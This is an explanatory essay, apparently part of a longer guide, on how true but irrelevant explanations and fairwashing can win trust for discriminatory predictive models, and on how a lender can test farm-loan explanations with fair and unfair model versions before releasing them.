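A lender can gain trust for an unfair model without lying. In a recent experiment, participants read only true information about a discriminatory model, and those who read the most trusted it the most.

### True details about an unfair model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used records of about 20,000 people who had taken the American bar exam, which most law graduates must pass before they can practise. They built a model whose only inputs were race and gender. It predicted that every black man would fail and that everyone else would pass.

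The researchers recruited participants online and asked each to judge whether eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. One group of 28 people saw nothing else. Another 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw those statistics as well as charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar past candidates.

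The additions were accurate but irrelevant to whether the model was fair. Correll and colleagues call them "trust junk", Wall and colleagues' term for displays that raise trust but have no meaningful connection with the model or its data.

| | Basic details, or basic details and accuracy | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% | 89.3% |
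| Satisfaction with the explanation (score) | 26.4 | 34.2 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The average trust score was 16.8 with the basic details, 20.1 with accuracy added and 25.3 with everything, but only the lowest and highest scores differed significantly.

Participants given the basic details rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 out of 7, while each of the other groups rated it at 4.8, a significant effect (p = 0.035). The effects on ratings of gender bias (p = 0.48), overall bias (p = 0.16) and ethics (p = 0.13) were not significant. One significant result out of four tests, at p = 0.035, is weak evidence. The race rating was as high with accuracy statistics alone as with all the information, so the extra charts don't seem to have contributed to it.

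Participants' comments fit the pattern in the race rating. Of the 28 people who saw only the basic details, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender and 8 said that important information was missing. Both kinds of comment were less common in the groups that saw more details. Nobody worked out exactly what the model did, and only three people came close.

It is a warning sign when fewer people ask for missing information even though the explanation still lacks what they need. Providers can look for this sign, which also appeared in the main loan study by Schoeffer and colleagues.

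The groups were small, so the true size of these effects is uncertain. The experiment also had no fair model for comparison. It therefore shows that trust in an unfair model can rise, but not whether trust in a fair one would have risen more.

The accuracy figure was misleading too. The model was right about 93.7% of candidates, but 94.8% of candidates passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate. The two sets of predictions differ only for black men. Among the black men the model predicted would fail, those who passed must therefore have outnumbered those who failed, by 11 for every 1,000 candidates overall.

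### Trust that follows the list of inputs

An early experiment showed how much trust depends on which features an explanation mentions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider whether a defendant had been in jail before or had missed a court date. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two facts.

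Of these students, 41 went on to the main study. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified versions, which reproduced 97% to 99% of the model's predictions. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender listed | Jail and missed court dates listed | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
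| Simplified version with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Simplified version with none of the four | No | No | 70% |
| Simplified version with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, but the differences are very large, and every version explained the same model. A simplified version could omit race and still match the model's predictions because other features acted as proxies for race. The researchers had told all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Most of those who saw the versions without race and gender still trusted them, though the study can't show whether trust would have been even higher without the warning.

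The students never saw how often the model classified black and white defendants as risky. They judged it by the inputs it appeared to use, as many people do. A provider can test for this failure by showing people explanations of a fair model and an unfair one, and checking whether trust rises equally for both.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined that term for deliberately using such explanations to promote the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They had in mind a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a simplified model that is fairer than the real one. Using data on incomes and reoffending, they found simplified models that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but looked considerably fairer. Correll and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include accurate details that mislead people without anyone intending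 it.

A simplified model can closely match the lender's model and still hide much of the gap between groups. Suppose the two models match on 950 of the 1,000 farmers, and the other 50 are all smallholders whom the lender refused but the simplified model approves. The lender will then appear to approve 230 of 400 smallholders (57.5%) instead of 180 (45%), and the gap with large farms will look like 11.5 points when it is really 24. An auditor can detect this by calculating the gap from the lender's actual decisions and comparing it with the gap in the simplified model.

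Misleading explanations are much harder to detect without those decisions. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that a misleading explanation built around one set of people could also justify unfair decisions about others. An auditor who tries the explanation on new applicants may therefore find nothing wrong with it. The paper also found that an explanation built for one model could even be used to justify another model's decisions.

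### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation may reassure people even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher with five pages to copy asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier.

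Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

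| People out of 10 who… | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each group had ten people, so these counts can only suggest an effect. The empty version also told people that following the recommendation would give them the best result, which may be why some of them chose the salad.

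Later evidence is less consistent about whether empty explanations please people. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that people solving puzzles were about as satisfied with empty advice as with useful advice, but scored higher with useful advice. Empty advice was not significantly more satisfying than no advice. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which tested explanations about when to claim a Social Security pension, argues that researchers rely too much on satisfaction and should measure what people do.

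A lender can write an empty explanation by accident. "Our model assessed your details and found that your application did not meet our criteria" sounds like a reason, but the farmer learns nothing from it that she didn't already know from the refusal. The sign of such an explanation is that people become more satisfied or confident but do no better on questions with right answers.

Language models may not catch the problem if a provider uses them in place of human testers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave two language models forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations of the SHAP values. When judging the size of the forecast's error, the models were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with the text added, a difference that was not significant. Explanations did not improve accuracy in any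 of five tasks. In a further test, adding text raised the models' confidence regardless of its content. Explanations also made the models worse at flagging forecasts based on unusual data, which are less reliable. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how farmers would respond.

### Following wrong predictions more closely

Misplaced reassurance does the most harm when a prediction is wrong. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a chart of what had raised or lowered each score.

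The researchers meant the charts to expose the errors. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV listed an above-average grade. Yet people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts had little effect when the scores were accurate.

People with charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), but they reported almost the same trust in it. A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem. A provider has to check whether people feel they understand more, or feel more satisfied, while detecting fewer errors. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had predicted the opposite, so it needs repeating.

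Explanations can also make people give less weight to their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a crucial piece of information and were told that the AI system lacked it. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they didn't see its reasoning, and more than 81% when they did. A loan officer who knows that a farmer planted late might give that knowledge less weight after reading a fluent account of the satellite readings.

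Not every experiment found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them the guesses of an AI that was right half the time. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave baseless explanations, although people who saw the explanations said they trusted it more. But only 31 people answered the trust questions. The group with explanations had also taken longer and guessed better before seeing any, so the groups may have differed by chance.

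People notice when a model is very bad. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), no type of explanation raised trust in a classifier that was right only 3% of the time. But this ability to notice bad models offers little protection against unfairness between groups, because an unfair model can still be right about most people.

### What a provider can change

One remedy is to remove details that don't help people judge the model, though it isn't always clear which details those are. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, the most helpful explanation included data the algorithm hadn't used. In the bar-exam study, the extra charts encouraged people to think the model used grades and test scores. A lender can keep unused data in an explanation if it labels the data "not used in this decision". It should cut material that only makes the model look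 sophisticated, such as the prestige of its developers. Even a simple explanation can mislead, since Kaufman and colleagues found that a chart's design can hide bias even when comprehension barely changes.

Every accuracy figure needs a baseline. The farm-loan model classifies 82% of applicants correctly, while approving everyone would be correct for 62%, because 620 of the 1,000 applicants are creditworthy. The model therefore does better than a trivial rule, unlike the bar-exam model. But beating a baseline doesn't show that a model is fair between groups, since the farm-loan model does so by 20 points and still has an equal opportunity gap.

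The lender should also state what the explanation cannot show: "These are the reasons for our decision. They do not show whether we treat smallholders and large farms alike." Such statements may have little effect by themselves. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer and two other interventions on 400 people using a language model's advice. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes from this experiment that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

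Loan officers may benefit more from explanations that argue both for and against a prediction than from explanations that only argue for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of answers people judge correct that are actually wrong. False trust was very high when explanations only argued for the AI's answer, and lowest when they gave points on both sides. An officer who accepted all 1,000 of the lender's predictions would have a false trust of 17.8%, because 178 are wrong. If an explanation raises false trust above 17.8%, the predictions the officer accepts are wrong more often than a random selection would be. The experiment used a language model's answers, so it doesn't show that two-sided explanations would reveal bias between groups.

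### Having someone else check the group results

None of these changes lets a farmer verify what the lender says about group fairness. An independent auditor has to do that, and needs the lender's decisions as well as its explanations. Demographic parity is the easiest measure to check. Suppose the auditor randomly draws 100 applications from smallholders and 100 from large farms, and finds approval rates of 45% and 69%. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error on the 24-point gap is about 13 points, so even this small sample would show that a gap exists, though not its exact size.

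The auditor should choose the sample, since a lender could leave out awkward cases. They should also confirm that the decisions came from the model now in use, and find out whether staff changed any of them. With access to the model, the auditor can run further tests, such as changing one feature of an application and running it again.

A little evidence suggests that looking at a model's results by group changes whether people trust it. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students from their original 47 ask the bail model questions, such as how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it, close to the 9.1% among students who had seen its actual rules.

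Even an independent auditor has to work from the same incomplete records as the lender, and has a reason to be lenient if the lender pays for the audit and can choose another auditor next year. The lender should therefore publish who did the audit, who paid for it, which groups and measures it covered, and what the auditor could not examine.

### When people distrust a fair model

One objection to warnings is that they may drive people away from a model that treats them well. Suppose the lender repairs its model so that it approves 180 of the 200 creditworthy smallholders instead of 140. If an alarming notice then stops one in ten of them from applying, about 18 will miss out on loans they would have got, cancelling nearly half of the 40 approvals gained by the repair.

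Experiments show that people undervalue good systems. Participants in the job-applicant study changed even the accurate scores by about 15 points on average (the paper's discussion says 10), which made their ratings less accurate. In the 2019 classifier study, adding an explanation lowered trust in a classifier that was 97% accurate. Neither experiment tested a warning about fairness or measured whether people would stop using a service.

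Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, argue that much public distrust of AI is well founded. Organisations often design systems to avoid trusting the wrong person, such as a borrower who defaults, and pay less attention to the people they wrongly turn away. In Indiana, an automated welfare system cut off thousands of people who were entitled to help, after labelling them uncooperative. People who have experienced this, or heard about it, have reason to be wary of the next system. Knowles and colleagues do not test their theory, but it suggests that a lender will build more trust by reducing wrongful refusals than by removing a warning.

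A lender with a fair model can also make its warning specific. "AI can be biased" gives a smallholder a reason to stay away but no way to judge whether the danger applies to her. The lender could instead tell her that her letter doesn't show how the lender treats different groups, then give their approval rates and name the auditor who checked them. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) similarly urges designers of AI visualisations, whose field has for years mainly tried to increase trust, to support both trust and scepticism.

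The experiments described here don't show how many farmers such a notice would deter. A lender can find out by introducing the notice in some districts first and comparing how many smallholders apply there and elsewhere.

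## Testing an explanation before it is released

If a lender introduces a notice in some districts first, it can see how many farmers the notice puts off, but not whether readers come to believe the right things about the model. It also can't see how farmers would have reacted to the same explanation of a fairer model, because it has only one model in use. It can find out by using invented applicants before it sends any letters. Belton and colleagues note that Britain's Consumer Duty rules already require financial firms, where appropriate, to test how their communications affect customers, though the regulator has no rules specifically about explaining AI.

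### Two versions of the model, with and without the explanation

Schoeffer and Kuehl proposed the basic design. They planned to show half the participants a fair lending model and half an unfair one, each with one of four types of explanation, and to add a control group that got no explanation.

The fair model in the test would approve men and women at equal rates, and the unfair model would decide mostly by gender. This makes the test too easy, because any explanation that lists the unfair model's inputs would reveal the bias. The lender should instead build an unfair model with the kind and amount of bias its own model might have, including bias that works through proxies for gender.

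In the farm-loan example, the unfair version can be the existing model, which approves 90% of creditworthy large farms and 70% of creditworthy smallholders. To make a fair version, the lender changes 54 decisions. It refuses 27 creditworthy large farmers whom the model approved, and approves 27 creditworthy smallholders whom the model refused. Both groups now have an approval rate of about 84% among the creditworthy, and both versions are right about 822 of the 1,000 applicants. Equal accuracy matters because people might otherwise prefer the fair version just for making fewer mistakes. (The lender shouldn't use this version for real loans, since it closes the gap partly by turning away good borrowers.)

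The lender then randomly assigns each person to one of the two versions, with or without the explanation, which makes four groups. Everyone reads about two smallholders and two large farmers, drawn at random from the 1,000, and sees the decision on each. People can learn very little about a 20-point gap from four decisions, so the two groups without an explanation should rate their versions about the same.

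Suppose the lender is considering two explanations. Explanation A gives clear reasons for each decision. Explanation B gives the same reasons and the number of creditworthy farmers the lender approved in each group, smallholders and large farmers. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how equally the lender treats creditworthy farmers in the two groups.

| | Fair version | Unfair version | Difference | Gain in discrimination |
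|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 | |
| Explanation A | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Explanation B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

"Discrimination" here means telling the two versions apart. The gain is

(fair − unfair, with the explanation) − (fair − unfair, without it).

Explanation A raises both ratings by 0.8, so it persuades people without teaching them anything about the model. Explanation B raises the fair version's rating by 0.8 and lowers the unfair version's by 1.1, so people have learned something about the model. In the earlier notation for goodwill (g) and information (i), A has g = 0.8 and i = 0, while B has g = −0.15 and i = 0.95. The gain is always twice i.

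If the lender had tested only the fair version, it would have seen the rating rise from 4.2 to 5.0 with either explanation, and it would have approved both. Testing only the unfair version could also mislead it. A vague warning that AI can be biased might lower the ratings of both versions to 3.0, but the lender would see only the unfair version's rating fall and mistake general suspicion for understanding.

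Published experiments often lack part of this design. For example, Correll and colleagues had no fair model, and Kaufman and colleagues had no group without a chart. The pattern for explanation B does occur in practice, though. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes a study in which explanations that helped people understand a distribution lowered perceived fairness when the distribution was unequal and raised it when the distribution was equal.

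### How many people to test

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 4 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ gain².

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary around their group's average. The 4 is there because the gain combines the averages of four groups, each affected by chance. The 1.96 means that if the true gain is zero, the test will wrongly detect one about 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a gain of the stated size.

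With a standard deviation of 1.4, detecting a gain of 0.5 takes 4 × 1.96 × 7.84 ÷ 0.25, or about 246 people per group.

| Gain to detect | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 683 | 2,732 |
| 0.5 | 246 | 984 |
| 1.0 | 62 | 248 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. A gain of 0.5 points is a more realistic target than 1.0, because Kaufman and colleagues found differences of only 0.33 standard deviations in perceived bias and 0.44 in trust between their fair and unfair models. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, those differences would be about 0.5 and 0.6 points.

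A small test also can't show that an explanation fails to inform people. If the lender tests 62 people per group and finds no gain, the margin of error is 0.7 points, so the true gain could still be large enough to matter. With 246 per group, the margin is 0.35 points. The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants. Those studies measured reliance and varied in design, but a study of that size split into four groups could reliably detect only gains of about 0.9 points or more.

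Testing both A and B takes only six groups, because both explanations can be compared with the same groups that see neither. Testing two explanations also makes a false positive more likely. The lender can compensate by halving the 5% significance threshold for each explanation, which raises the number of people needed per group from 246 to about 298. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) made this kind of correction in its credit experiment. It calculated that it needed 2,215 people per group to detect a difference of five percentage points in correct judgments (*Annex. Credit where credit is due*, 2025). A pre-test had suggested that people would be right 87.5% of the time, but the FCA based its calculation on 50%, where answers vary most, in case the real task proved harder.

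Before collecting any data, the lender should write down its main question, its sample size and the smallest gain it would accept. It also needs a rule for people who drop out. The FCA counted dropouts' missing answers as wrong, but that doesn't work for fairness ratings, which have no wrong answer. For these, the lender can check whether similar numbers of people dropped out of each group, then see if its conclusion still holds when it fills in the missing ratings with those least favourable to the explanation.

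### What to ask and what to record

The test needs a separate question for each belief, with a known right answer where possible.

| Belief or behaviour | Question or task | Should answers differ between versions? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between groups | "Among farmers who would repay, how equally does this lender treat smallholders and large farms?" (1–7) | Yes |
| Size of the gap | "Of 100 smallholders who would repay, how many does the lender approve? And of 100 large farms?" | Yes: 84 and 84, or 70 and 90 |
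| Accuracy | "For how many of every 100 applicants does the model predict correctly whether they will repay?" | No: 82 for both |
| Trust in the provider | "How honest is this lender with farmers like you?" (1–7) | Not necessarily |
| Behaviour | Choosing whether to pay for a review of a refusal | Yes |

The question about the size of the gap comes closest to measuring appropriate trust. Someone who answers 80 and 88 for the unfair version thinks the gap is 8 points when it is 20. The rating is easier to give, but it doesn't show whether people know how large the gap is.

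Existing questionnaires can't replace these questions. Daish and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard way of asking about perceived fairness, which makes studies hard to compare. Schoeffer and Kuehl recommend four established scales from research on justice in organisations, covering outcomes, procedures, respectful treatment and the quality of the explanation. The scale for outcomes includes questions such as whether applicants' qualifications justify the decisions. A farmer could agree that they do after reading one sensible refusal, without knowing anything about other smallholders. The scales can still help researchers find out what else an explanation changes.

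The lender should also check whether participants share its fairness standard, because the fair version still approves 65% of all large farms and 52% of all smallholders. A farmer who cares about overall approval rates could understand the explanation and still call this version unfair.

The questionnaire in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) has other problems to avoid. It was written for people in Bangladesh and covers ride-sharing prices, beauty filters, advertisements, educational recommendations and AI assistants. Many questions allow only "yes" or "no", or "fair" or "unfair", so they can't register a small change. Others ask people to predict their own reaction, such as whether openness about pricing would make it feel fairer, whereas the four-group test measures that reaction. Rasel and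 colleagues were still collecting data and gave no figures on how reliable the questions were, so a lender would have to test them itself.

Several of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured trust with a questionnaire called Trust in Automation, which is about whether a system works reliably. People could correctly give the unfair version a high score, since the model is right for 82% of applicants. The lender could use this questionnaire alongside the accuracy question, but not to measure trust in fairness.

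Stated trust is a poor guide to reliance, so the test should also include a decision with money at stake. Each participant could get 10 tokens, exchangeable for cash, and see a smallholder drawn at random from those their version refused. They could then keep the tokens or spend all 10 on a review that pays 45 if the refusal was wrong. The unfair version wrongly refused 60 of the 220 smallholders it turned down (27%), so a review returns about 12 tokens on average. The fair version wrongly refused 33 of 193 (17%), so a review returns about 8, which is less than the 10 tokens spent. Participants don't need to calculate these returns. The lender checks whether the explanation leads them to request more reviews of the unfair version than of the fair one.

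Measuring yes-or-no behaviour takes a bigger sample than measuring ratings. Detecting a rise of ten percentage points in the share of people who request a review may require up to 784 people per group. A smaller test can still record requests, but the lender should treat them only as supporting evidence.

Every test group has to get the same offer of a review. If only the new letter mentioned it, requests would rise regardless of the explanation. In the FCA experiment, every message told applicants that they could challenge the decision if they gave a valid reason. Participants should also decide whether to request a review before they answer the questions about fairness, which might otherwise prompt them to request one. Afterwards, the lender can ask why they did or didn't, as Belton and colleagues did each time a participant accepted or challenged a result.

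Loan officers need a different measure because they can accept or reject the model's advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their own decision before seeing the advice and could then change it. Suppose an officer is wrong at first on 40 applications where the model is right, and switches to the right answer on 30. On another 20, the officer is right at first and the model is wrong, but the officer keeps the right answer on only 8. The officer follows good advice 75% of the time and resists bad advice 40% of the time. A good explanation should raise the second figure without lowering the first. The lender should calculate both figures separately for smallholders and large farms, because an officer might catch the model's mistakes in only one group.

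The lender should use comprehension questions to check that people understand the explanation before the main test begins. It might require at least 80% of pilot participants to say correctly which group was more likely to be wrongly refused, and rewrite the explanation if fewer do.

In the main test, the lender should keep people who get comprehension questions wrong, because real letters will also reach people who misread them. If explanation B confused half its readers and they were dropped, the lender would be comparing only the readers who understood B with everyone in the groups that got no explanation.

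### Testing with farmers

An online panel is a cheap way to find bad wording, but its members may never have farmed or been refused a loan. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or online workers, and that many of these studies gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. A lender should therefore repeat the test with farmers before relying on the result.

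Cooperatives can help the lender find farmers for the test. The lender should draw names at random from the full membership list, because a manager might pick the most confident or best-connected members. It also needs farmers who don't belong to a cooperative and some who have been refused loans. To find out whether smallholders in particular can tell the versions apart, it needs about 246 of them in each group. Smallholders' experience may lead them to doubt both versions. In the experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, all 19 non-binary participants found the model they saw discriminatory, whether it was fair or biased.

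Many farmers will need the questions read aloud. Rasel and colleagues presented their survey in Bangla and English side by side, offered paper forms and spoken help, and first tested it on eight to ten people. Their answer options still wouldn't suit most farmers, since the highest age group is "above 30" and the list of occupations doesn't include farming. A seven-point scale is also hard to remember when someone reads it aloud. The interviewer can instead ask whether the treatment was equal, unequal or somewhere in between, and then how strongly the farmer feels about it. Offering three strengths on each side, plus the middle answer, still gives seven points.

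People may also give answers that please the interviewer. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports on 450 interviews in Bangalore. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. With a foreign interviewer who needed a translator, they were five times as likely.

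If courtesy raises every rating by the same amount, it doesn't affect the gain. But it could push ratings so close to 7 that there is no room for a difference. It could also stop people from criticising the unfair version, which would make explanation B look less informative than it is. The lender can reduce these risks by hiring interviewers from an independent organisation, who should say that they didn't write the letters. Farmers can listen to the explanation on headphones so that the interviewer doesn't know which version they heard. Each interviewer should also work with all four groups, or a difference between interviewers could look like an effect of the explanation.

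Farmers in the same village often have similar opinions because they deal with the same loan agent and talk to one another. If the lender gives everyone in a village the same version and explanation, it learns less from each extra person there. It has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people interviewed per village and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between villages. With 20 people per village and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 480 farmers instead of 246, which means 24 villages per group and 96 in all.

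Randomising farmers within each village avoids most of this problem, since every group then contains people from every village. Neighbours may compare what they heard, but this is less likely if the lender finishes each village in a single day. When the lender can manage that, randomising within villages is usually the better choice.

No farmer's own loan should depend on the test, and the letters should come from an invented lender so that nobody avoids a real one because of a made-up gap. Before leaving the village, the interviewers should tell everyone that the lender and its figures were invented, including the people who saw the fair version, because they may have become too trusting. The interviewers should then ask the people who saw the unfair version what they now believe about local lenders, correct any misunderstanding, and leave a phone number for questions.

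Tests with invented applicants can't show what people do when their own loan is at stake. Once an explanation has passed such a test, the lender can send it to a random half of the real farmers it refuses, and the old letter to the rest. It should count how many farmers in each half request a review and how many of those reviews find a mistake. If the explanation leads to more requests, that is a good sign as long as the extra reviews find mistakes about as often as those requested after the old letter. This trial can't replace the four-group test, because real farmers see only one version of the model.

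### What to change after the test

In the table, "rises" and "falls" describe how people who saw the explanation differed from people who saw the same version of the model without it. The lender should treat a change smaller than the margin of error as no clear change.

| Result | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating rises for the fair version and falls for the unfair one | The explanation informs people | Release it and monitor reviews of real refusals |
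| Rises equally for both | It persuades people whether or not the model is fair | Don't release it. Add results for each group and cut details that only impress |
| Falls equally for both | It makes people suspicious of any model | Replace general warnings with figures for this model |
| Falls for the unfair version, with no clear change for the fair one | People notice unfairness but gain no confidence in a fair model | Release it, and consider adding an independent check of the figures |
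| Rises for the fair version, with no clear change for the unfair one | People recognise a fair model but don't notice a gap | Say plainly which group does worse, then test again |
| No clear change for either | People missed the information, or the test was too small | Check comprehension and the margin of error before rewriting |
| Falls for the fair version and rises for the unfair one | People are reading the figures backwards | Don't release it. Check the wording, translation and direction of any scale |
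| Ratings separate the two versions, but review requests don't | People see the problem but don't act on it, or too few took part to show a difference | Make reviews cheaper and easier to request, and check the sample size |
| Ratings of accuracy also separate the two versions | People assume that an unfair model is also inaccurate | State the accuracy separately, with a baseline |
| Trust in the provider rises for both, but fairness ratings don't separate the versions | The lender has gained goodwill without informing anyone about fairness | Don't present the result as evidence of trust in the model's fairness |
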